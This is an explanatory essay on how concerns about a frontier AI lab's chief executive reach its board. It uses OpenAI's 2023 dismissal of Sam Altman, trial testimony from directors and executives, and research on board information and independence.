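# How disputes over a frontier AI lab's chief executive reach its board

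## How a board oversees a chief executive, and why it depends on senior staff

A company's board of directors holds final authority over it, including the power to hire and remove the chief executive, who runs it from day to day. Senior staff at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have sometimes come to distrust their chief executive over model safety or honesty, and directors are among the few people who can act on that distrust. The fullest record comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. Much of that record exists because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Former directors and executives testified under oath when the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

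### What a board is for

Directors question the executives who run the company, approve the largest decisions and give advice. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025), which surveys the boards of the large US companies in the S&P 500 every year, lists a board's standing duties as supervising and advising management, keeping it within the law, guiding long-term strategy, overseeing risk and planning for the chief executive's succession. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the Oakland jury that one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and evaluate their work, and that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive it finds is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of the testimony is conventional.

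Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company, at least on paper; in practice they often approve names that the sitting board puts forward. A nonprofit has no owners, so someone else has to do the choosing. At OpenAI in 2023 the directors chose one another. (Both leading labs now work differently: a foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and at Anthropic a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.)

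An independent director is a board member who is not an executive of the company and has no tie to it that would compromise their judgment of its management. An executive who sits on the board, by contrast, has to judge their own boss. Independent directors hold 86% of the seats on S&P 500 boards, which average 10.7 members. Their distance from the company lets them judge its management more freely, but it also leaves them knowing little about the company, because they do not work there and many have another full-time job.

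### OpenAI's board in 2023

Six people sat on OpenAI's board until the day of the dismissal. Three were co-founders who worked there: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the days after the dismissal, explained that a majority of directors could add or remove members and that the board answered only to itself.

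The three independent directors were half of the six-member board, so they could not remove Altman without the vote of one of the insiders. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. Had they all stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would not have been a majority. OpenAI (2023) described a majority of the board as independent when it announced the dismissal. This was true once Altman and Brockman had gone, because three of the four remaining directors were independent.

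Brockman's position was awkward too, because he chaired the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive he worked under. Large companies often do no better. According to Spencer Stuart, the chief executive also chairs the board at 39% of S&P 500 companies, while 42% have an independent chair.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the unusual ownership structure that these six people controlled. They were the board of a tax-exempt nonprofit, which wholly owned a small company that did almost nothing except control other entities. That company was the general partner, the partner with the power to manage, of a limited partnership in which employees and investors held stakes with capped returns. It also managed a further company beneath the partnership, in which Microsoft held a large minority stake. The nonprofit's directors therefore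 governed the whole structure, regardless of who had supplied the money. The lower company's operating agreement warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which OpenAI describes as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at every kind of task) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors held no shares in the business.

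On paper this is about as strong a position as a board can have. Aprill and her co-authors wrote that the directors were doing their duty if they acted because they could no longer supervise Altman. But they thought he seemed to have gathered so much power inside the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. This difficulty is called key-person risk, the harm a company would suffer if one particular leader left, or if it depended on that leader too much to remove them. Most boards prepare for the leader's departure. In Spencer Stuart's survey of nominating committee chairs, 84% said their board had a formal emergency plan or had picked an interim successor, although 69% spent ten hours a year or less on succession. OpenAI's board also had a successor ready, and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive when it announced Altman's removal.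 But a company with a successor ready may still depend on the person who left.

### What directors can know

S&P 500 boards meet between seven and eight times a year. Most directors see little information between meetings. In an annual survey by the magazine Corporate Board Member, 53% said they do not often receive real-time data. Management prepares most of the information they do see.

*What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines a year of detailed board minutes from companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. Supervisory issues made up 67% of those discussed. Management presented the board with a single option 99% of the time. The board disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of issues and asked for further information on 8%.

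That 3.3% may simply mean that competent executives bring sensible proposals, or sound out directors beforehand and drop whatever would fail. But a director who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with. In 63% of meetings, the boards did at least one thing beyond assent, such as asking for more information, taking an initiative or voting differently from the chief executive. The sample is small and unusual. NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary of the study, counts nine state-controlled companies between 2007 and 2009. The study is valuable because it uses minutes, which record what boards did, rather than surveys, which depend on what directors remember or would like to believe.

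OpenAI's former directors described a worse version of the same problem. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure only worked if the organisation's leadership kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Altman responded that there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

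The ChatGPT episode cannot show which of them is right about motive. Directors are equally uninformed whether a chief executive hides a launch or doesn't think it worth mentioning, and the two look alike to them. In November 2023 the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered it in doing its job. Candour in this sense means giving the board true and complete information, including information it did not know to ask for.

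### Why a stricter board may hear less

Making a board tougher and more independent can backfire, as Adams and Ferreira (2007) showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board advises the chief executive, who likes good advice, but it also monitors the chief executive, who dislikes monitoring because the board may end up taking a decision out of their hands. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it relies on the chief executive for facts about the company. Each disclosure therefore brings the chief executive better advice but also closer supervision.

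An earlier working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005), sets the game out in steps:

1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board with some degree of independence, *I*, between 0 and 1.
2. The company faces a non-routine decision. Many projects are possible and it can carry out only one. With probability *c*, the chief executive alone learns a relevant fact, θ; otherwise the board knows it too. A chief executive who alone knows θ chooses whether to reveal it.
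3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how intensively to monitor. Call that intensity π.
4. With probability π the monitoring succeeds and the board imposes the project it prefers. With probability 1 − π the chief executive keeps the choice, and the board can only advise.

In the model, monitoring takes an independent board less effort because its members' careers do not depend on the chief executive, so a more independent board picks a higher π. Good advice helps the chief executive only in the 1 − π of cases where they still make the decision, and that share shrinks as the board gets stricter. Revealing θ also makes the board's own information more useful, which makes the board more likely to step in. Past some level of independence, the benefit of better advice no longer outweighs the risk of intervention, and the chief executive withholds θ. Shareholders may then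 do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the chief executive will share more information with it.

This is a deduction, and how well it applies to an AI lab depends on its assumptions. The assumption that chief executives value control seems safe. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who argued in 2002 that a formal vote to overrule a chief executive amounts to firing them. Other assumptions fit OpenAI less well. The basic model assumes that the board acts for shareholders, and OpenAI's nonprofit had none. It also assumes that the chief executive can lose only control over one decision. Directors considering a dismissal threaten much more than that, so the chief executive would probably tell them even less, though the model does not prove this.

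In Adams and Ferreira's paper, the board does not penalise a chief executive for withholding information, a detail that matters more here than it does there. A board could in principle promise to do so. But Adams and Ferreira point out that part-time directors may not know what information they need, which is again the problem of candour, and this makes such a promise hard to write down or enforce.

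The model also assumes that the chief executive is the board's only inside source. A footnote mentions work by another economist, Raheja, on boards that can learn from additional insiders, but the model leaves them out. If a chief scientist or a company lawyer can tell the directors what the chief executive knows, the chief executive gains less by withholding it, and a strict board can still be well informed. Adams and Ferreira suggest separating the board's advising and monitoring jobs, as countries with separate supervisory boards do, so that the chief executive can confide in the advisers without also informing the monitors. OpenAI had no such split in 2023, so the directors' remaining option was to learn from other insiders.

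### Who sees what the directors cannot

Few people inside a frontier lab have the information a board needs to oversee the chief executive. The head of research knows what a new model can do months before the public does, and how much computing power safety work actually gets. The chief technology officer knows the launch schedule and which tests teams ran or skipped before a launch. Safety staff, who find, measure or reduce the models' risks, know the test results and whether anyone acted on them. Company lawyers know what legal advice they gave, which other people sometimes misreport.

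Murati's testimony shows why a board depends on senior staff to oversee a chief executive. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviews models before release, and that she did not believe this was true. According to trial coverage in The Mendocino Voice (2026), when Musk's lawyer listed Murati among the witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. To find out who was right, an outside director would have needed to learn from Murati what she had heard and from the lawyers what they had advised, but had no reason to ask.

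All of these people normally report to the chief executive, directly or through someone who does. In November 2023 Murati led research, product and safety at OpenAI and reported to Altman. On the organisation chart, a safety lead's concern would have had to go through Murati and then Altman to reach the directors. Sutskever was the exception because he sat on the board, though he also worked under Altman. The general counsel, who heads the legal department, owes a professional duty to the company rather than to its chief executive, but usually answers to the chief executive in everyday matters. Management can also close a safety team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team for preparing for artificial general intelligence, told the Oakland jury that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve it. She left rather than take another post there.

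### Escalation, and what is not escalation

Escalation means taking a concern above the person who would normally handle it. Most complaints can go up several levels. When the complaint is about the chief executive, everyone who would normally handle it works for the chief executive, so it can only be escalated to the board.

Staff can reach the board in two ways. A formal channel is a reporting procedure set out in company policy or law, such as a hotline whose reports go to a board committee. An informal channel is a private conversation, message or memo outside any such procedure, like the memo about Altman that Sutskever compiled for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. Either way, the information stays inside the company, with people legally entitled to it.

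Leaking sends information outside the company, to a journalist or another outsider with no right to it. Companies treat this very differently from raising a concern internally, and who received the information may matter more than what it was. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, the dismissals took place in autumn 2026. The accusation doesn't show whether the researchers had safety concerns or had tried to raise them with the board. Whistleblowing to a regulator also sends information outside the company, but it goes to a public authority with powers of its own, and the law may protect the whistleblower.

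Ordinary disagreement is harder to distinguish from escalation. If a chief scientist argues to the chief executive that a product is shipping too early and loses, the scientist has not escalated anything, and most such arguments should end there. Telling a director afterwards that the board has heard a false account of the product's safety tests is escalation, even though the underlying dispute may be the same. The director then has to work out how much of the complaint is about the tests and how much is about losing the argument.

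## What complaints about a chief executive allege

Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's independent directors ran to 52 pages. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Later sections dealt with the safety review of a new model and with retaliation against people who raised concerns. Sutskever confirmed this under oath in October 2025, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. A director who receives such a memo has to assess each complaint separately, because the complaints need different evidence and different responses.

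### Four kinds of complaint

Critics of a chief executive may object to how much risk the company takes, a breach of a safety procedure it had agreed to follow, a lack of candour with the board, or how the chief executive treats colleagues.

People who disagree about risk often accept the same facts. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for keeping highly capable AI under control, left in May 2024 after "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported. In such a case, directors have little to establish beyond what the leadership decided and what it knew about the dangers. They can still tell the chief executive to slow down, or look for a more cautious one, but they would be changing the company's strategy rather than punishing misconduct. Breaking a promise, however, could be misconduct. Leike also said that management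 had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised, according to a second article in Fortune (2024), and Brockman responded by publicly explaining the company's overall strategy. A director would test Leike's claim by comparing the promise with what the team received.

To show that a chief executive breached a safety procedure, a complainant needs the rule, evidence that it applied to the case, and evidence that the chief executive ordered the breach or knew about it. Approval logs and release dates settle much of this. In a young organisation, it can be harder to establish whether the rule applied. Toner testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). When rules are that loose, an executive may honestly think that a release falls outside them.

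Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. That seems right when a chief executive deliberately skips a review, since nobody could have known beforehand that the model was safe. Toner called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry." After an honest mistake, a board would do better to fix the procedure.

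To judge a complaint about lack of candour, a director has to compare what the chief executive told the board with what the chief executive knew at the time, then decide whether the difference was large enough to matter. Minutes, board papers and emails are the best evidence. Silence can also show a lack of candour, but it leaves directors with no statement to compare with the facts. A proven and serious lapse gives directors a reason to act even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

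Complaints about the treatment of colleagues rest mainly on what colleagues say, so a director should hear from several who have not discussed their accounts with each other. Messages and personnel files also help. Most such complaints call for a warning or coaching. Murati testified that Altman had undermined and at times deceived her, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Retaliation is more serious, because people who fear it stop talking to directors.

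Early press reports attributed Altman's dismissal to a disagreement over risk. Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever differed over how fast to sell AI products and how to limit their potential harm. The directors gave other reasons under oath. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley's "buckets of concerns" were resistance to oversight, lies, and worries senior leaders had raised.

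Neither director listed the pace of commercialisation. They had some incentive to leave it out, since a dismissal for dishonesty is easier to defend than one over strategy. Sutskever, at least, connected the two, telling the jury that he thought Altman's behaviour was bad for the safe development of AI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

### "Not consistently candid"

The board publicly accused Altman of a pattern that could include silence as well as lying, but it did not name a single false statement. Four directors with different grievances could probably all agree to this wording, and Altman could hardly answer it. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that, according to his testimony, the directors told him nothing more than this when they dismissed him and would not explain their reasons.

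Altman gave his own account in May 2026. He refused to concede that the old board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication, The Mendocino Voice reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury. He said he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", DW reported. He also conceded that he had not told the truth at times in his life, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026). Outside the court, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called Musk's case "character assassination" and said that Molo had made untrue statements when questioning Altman.

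Most of this is a denial of intent. A board can conclude that it has been working with bad information without proving intent. But it needs some view of intent before deciding what to do, because a careless chief executive might improve under clearer reporting rules, while a deceptive one would probably find a way around them.

### Why a board might rank candour first

Lack of candour is arguably the gravest complaint a board can receive, worse even than a skipped safety test. Directors use the chief executive's reports to judge everything else, including the risks the company runs, whether it follows its own procedures, and how it treats its staff. If those reports are unreliable, so are the directors' judgments, and the directors cannot tell which ones are wrong. False reports may also keep them from ever learning about reckless conduct that they could otherwise stop.

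Directors do have some sources of information besides the chief executive. In two of the episodes below, somebody uncovered a discrepancy with a simple check. Toner asked for some paperwork, and Murati asked a lawyer. So the board's oversight was damaged but still worked to some degree. But part-time directors can check only a few things, and finding one discrepancy gives them little idea how many they have missed. Staff can also become unreliable sources. McCauley testified that people at OpenAI were copying Altman's behaviour, creating "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Field and Lopatto 2026). Altman denied having fostered such a culture. If McCauley was right, a director who went around the chief executive to the staff might have got no better information.

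The argument also holds only if a false report on one subject is a reason to doubt the rest, which depends on why it was false. A mistake about a date is little reason to doubt the next report. Murati complained that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, which is a milder charge than plotting to deceive them. It may be nearly as bad for a board, because someone with that habit is least reliable about unwelcome news, which directors most need to hear.

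Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that lack of candour does the most damage to oversight, not that it does the most damage overall. An honest chief executive with a reckless plan and a compliant board could cause far more harm than one who misleads the board about a minor test. Honest reports are also of little use to directors who cannot, in practice, overrule the chief executive.

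I expect most chief executives would object that leaving things out is not deceit, because everyone in the job has to select what to report. No board could read everything a company produces in a week, and even deciding which options to put before the board is a selection.

A chief executive has to choose what to report to the board, so not every omission is a lapse, but this does not excuse a false statement of fact. An omission is more serious if a director had asked about the subject, if the missing fact would have changed a vote, or if the chief executive had a personal stake in it. It also matters whether the omissions are all of bad news, because someone who is merely busy will sometimes forget to mention good news too.

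### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

The clearest allegation of a false statement to OpenAI's board concerns GPT-4, which the company was preparing for release in late 2022. New features needed approval from a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one, according to a summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in 2026, added that Toner had requested the documentation and found that the most controversial features lacked approval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

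If Farrow is right, documents support the part of this allegation about what the safety board had approved. The allegation also depends on exactly what Altman told the directors. An executive who expects an approval the next morning may speak of it as done, which is sloppy but not a lie. Claiming three approvals when there was only one is harder to explain that way. At the trial, Altman answered such charges with a general denial, saying that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not meant to deceive anyone.

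Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. A report on the trial, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, counted the episode among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. The Atlantic wrote in 2025 that Altman "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols, probably the India test (quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*).

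Microsoft carried out the test, so the breach of procedure was primarily Microsoft's. The separate complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it, and this depends on when he found out. If he knew for weeks, the directors had a serious grievance, because a partner had bypassed a safeguard that OpenAI relied on, but if he learned of it when they did, he had nothing to disclose. The published accounts are journalists' reports of what insiders told them, so the evidence about when he found out is second-hand. Altman again gave his general reply.

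*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, seems to conflate two separate events. According to the article, McCauley testified that Altman misstated the lawyers' advice about another model, GPT-4 Turbo, before its launch in India.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner testified to this, and Zilis, who was also a director then, supported her account. Zilis said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Both accounts are first-hand. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner has no such ties and gave the same account.

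The dispute is over what Altman's silence about the launch meant. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company. Altman's general answer about misunderstandings fits this episode better than most. ChatGPT's success makes the omission look worse now than it may have at the time, and a director should judge it by how Altman could have expected the launch to go. I give it less weight than the GPT-4 approvals for that reason, and because nobody says he told the board anything false in this case.

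Once directors had complained about the launch, Altman knew they wanted to hear about such things beforehand, so a later omission is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

### Who owned the Startup Fund

Hagey reported that board members were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Field and Lopatto, summarising the testimony live from the courtroom, wrote that his lack of candour about the fund was the primary reason for his dismissal. Toner's own words were that there was "no one single cause", and they deserve more weight than a reporter's live summary.

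Altman acknowledged in testimony that he held the fund. He said he had become its general partner temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else in the role would have faced "adverse tax consequences." He also said he never received any money from it. Company filings could confirm the rest of his account.

This is a good answer to a charge of self-dealing, but not to the directors' complaint that they had not known about the arrangement. A tax reason for holding the fund would have been easy to put in a board paper. But an executive who regards an arrangement as a formality and makes nothing from it may not think to declare it as an interest. To settle the question, a director would want to see what Altman had disclosed in writing about his outside interests, and when.

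Molo also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, since Altman held an indirect interest through another company. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

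Zilis had also objected to a possible Helion deal, but on different grounds. Her disagreement was about risk, as she questioned why OpenAI would place a major bet on a technology with no product. The deal also involved a conflict of interest because Altman and Brockman were both investors in Helion, but she already knew this and could weigh it.

### The legal department's view of a new model

The complaint with the strongest sworn evidence is that Altman misreported legal advice to Mira Murati about a new model's safety review. When asked under oath whether he had told her the truth, she said no, according to Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). She had gone to Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies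 under oath* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati's evidence about what Altman told her is first-hand, but her evidence about what the lawyers thought is hearsay, because only Kwon could give that first-hand. Sutskever's memo also includes screenshots from Murati, under a heading about Altman lying to her. Together, this evidence makes a strong case that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts. Kwon may still have said something hedged, and Altman may have heard what he wanted to hear. Altman told the jury that he did not agree with her.

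It is less clear whether anyone skipped a safety review. Molo asked Schizer to assume that someone had. But TokenFeed, which is not a strong source, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Sutskever, who had written up the allegation for the directors, testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. If Murati did send the model through the safety board, the review was not skipped, and the complaint is only about a false statement to a colleague.

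That colleague was not on the board, so the episode is only indirect evidence that Altman lacked candour toward the directors, though people often cite it as the prime example. If he was willing to misquote the company's lawyers to the executive in charge of safety, directors had reason to wonder whether he described legal advice to them accurately.

### Toner's paper and the memo's second-hand claims

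Another allegation is about candour between directors. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that was partly critical of OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. According to the trial testimony, Altman told Sutskever that another board member, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign. McCauley said she had never suggested it. Sutskever heard what Altman said and McCauley knew what she had said, so together they could prove the allegation first-hand, while Toner's account of it is hearsay.

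I think the allegation that Altman gave one director a false account of another's view, in order to change who sat on the board that supervised him, is among the gravest if true, even though no AI model was involved. His general denial covers it. There was also a real concern about the paper. Sutskever himself thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported asking Toner to leave, so Altman could have made that case openly.

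The rest of the memo was mostly about how Altman treated his executives. Murati testified that her main concern was that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." In 2022 she had described some of her frustrations in a document about his management style and lack of transparency, which Hayden Field reported on for The Verge. Sutskever gave the example that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever called this lying, though another observer might see it as an attempt to put off an argument.

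Other items in the memo came to Sutskever second-hand. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher. Sutskever said Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, but admitted that he did not know the demands precisely. He also included a claim about Altman's previous job that Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and did not ask Lightcap about it. He did not speak to Kwon either, or to the person who had sat in on the meetings described in his section on retaliation. He said it had not occurred to him to do so, and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

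Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had little to gain financially from attacking Altman in court, although he now runs a rival company. In his deposition he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand reports should prompt further investigation. Murati has since sworn to parts of what he passed on, so those parts have better support now than they had in 2023.

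## How executives' concerns reached OpenAI's independent directors in 2022 and 2023

By the time Sutskever wrote his memo, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, Murati had put her own complaints to Altman in writing, and the three independent directors had heard Sutskever's case in conversation. Nobody used a formal channel. The concerns reached the directors through phone calls, private conversations and screenshots, and Altman apparently knew nothing about these exchanges until a few minutes before the board announced his dismissal.

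Most of this account comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whose memory of 2023 is right. Musk's lawyers chose questions to make Altman look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers chose theirs to make the directors look careless.

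### Waiting for a different board

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever at his October 2025 deposition how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. Sutskever said "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible, but that he had been considering it for at least a year. He said he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

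Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at trial that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a milder account, in which he spent a year thinking about his concerns rather than gathering proof. His deposition fits the milder account, since he said there that the directors asked him for screenshots only after they had begun talking.

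Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023. Before then, Sutskever and the three remaining independent directors would have been one vote short of a majority, but after the departures the four of them had one. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority to remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, so the four could act, if they agreed, without calling a meeting that Altman and Brockman would have attended. Sutskever recalled that the three departures came in quick succession and had different causes, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he brought them about.

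Because he waited, the independent directors apparently went a year or more without the opinion of the colleague best placed to tell them whether Altman's reports were accurate.

Zilis might have given Sutskever a fifth vote earlier. She testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances", Khaleej Times reported. But after the dismissal she texted Altman her support and told him she had "no idea what's going on", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Her concerns probably fell well short of wanting him removed, and the four directors who dismissed him do not seem to have consulted her.

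### Murati's complaints to Altman himself

Murati first took her criticisms to Altman, apparently giving him a document dated 30 September 2022 directly, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She wrote that constant panic about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn." She said the company talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything at once, because staff were repeatedly pressured to change priorities. She also objected to hearing from other people what Altman thought was going wrong, and asked him to tell her himself.

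In one passage, Murati wrote that OpenAI's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number." But her main remedy was a modest one, that Altman "get informed" by coming to her when he thought something was going badly and asking for detailed reviews until he understood it.

These are a manager's complaints, addressed to the right person, and none required a director's involvement. Murati agreed in her deposition, where she stood by the criticisms and called her concerns "completely management related."

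Murati's feedback eventually reached the directors. Sutskever's memo had a section titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", with screenshots of a review she had written of Altman. It is unclear whether this review was the 2022 document or a later one. Altman has rejected his former colleagues' accounts only in general terms.

Murati wrote to Altman first, so some of her complaints were on record more than a year before his dismissal. This makes it hard to argue that she invented them in the autumn of 2023. Writing to him also gave him a chance to answer the complaints, but it showed him that she was a critic. If her screenshots had leaked from the board, he would quickly have guessed that they came from her.

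### The first private talks

Robertson and colleagues reported Toner's testimony that the process leading to Altman's dismissal started when Sutskever contacted her and expressed serious concerns about Altman. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, summarising Keach Hagey's book, describes a more hesitant start, in which Sutskever made a rare call to Toner but suggested that she talk to Murati instead of saying what he thought.

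Both versions could be true if there was more than one conversation. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not had much contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before the call, which confirms at least that the call was unusual. If he did hold back at first, he was probably being careful. If Toner had gone straight to Altman, Sutskever could have said he had only recommended talking to the chief technology officer.

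Accounts differ more sharply over whether Murati approached the board or the board approached her. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the dismissal. Hagey writes that Sutskever sent Toner to her. The difference matters because an executive who goes to the board uninvited has chosen to go over her boss's head, whereas answering a director's questions is part of her job. Toner's testimony establishes that the directors talked with Murati and that what she told them mattered, but it doesn't show who initiated the contact.

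Sutskever also spoke with all three independent directors. He told them that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Karen Hao's article in The Atlantic, which Slashdot quotes. This went further than Murati's complaint about management, because Sutskever was judging whether Altman could be trusted with artificial general intelligence, the organisation's purpose. At the trial, he similarly said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", Reuters reported.

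The three directors already had doubts about Altman when Sutskever tried to persuade them. In the summer of 2023, one of them had learned by chance of a problem with the OpenAI Startup Fund. Futurism writes that the board found out Altman owned the fund only after months of obfuscation. Altman denies having tried to deceive the board. According to Field's summary, Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns "materially advanced" those the board already had.

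The people in these conversations also had their own interests. Bloomberg reported that Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever then appealed to several directors. Toner's seat was in question that month because of her paper. Neither fact makes the complaints false. If Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year, his doubts were older than his demotion. But the demotion may explain why he acted when he did, and the directors should have asked him about it.

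### The request for documents

The independent directors asked Sutskever for the memo after he had told them its main charge in person. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, though he also said it was either D'Angelo or all three directors together. He couldn't remember when the request was made or its exact words, only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether Sutskever had screenshots.

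Asking Sutskever for documents was probably the most useful thing the directors did before the vote. Until then they had one colleague's opinion of another. To answer the request, Sutskever had to attach dates and names to his accusations, which gave the directors something they could check later. It also meant that he wrote the case against Altman, although he was a director who would have to vote on it.

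### The 52-page memo

The memo opened with the charge that Altman lied and undermined his executives. The rest was organised by topic, with screenshots under each heading. One section covered what Altman had told Murati about the lawyers' view of a model's safety review. Another, headed "Pitting People Against Each Other", listed conflicts by the names of the people involved, such as "Daniela versus Mira" (Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic). Another covered an episode with Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. The pages on retaliation and a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman came towards the end.

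Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he had chosen them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence." He at first couldn't say how he had obtained the texts between Altman and Brockman, then thought Murati had supplied those too. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but did not definitely remember doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors.

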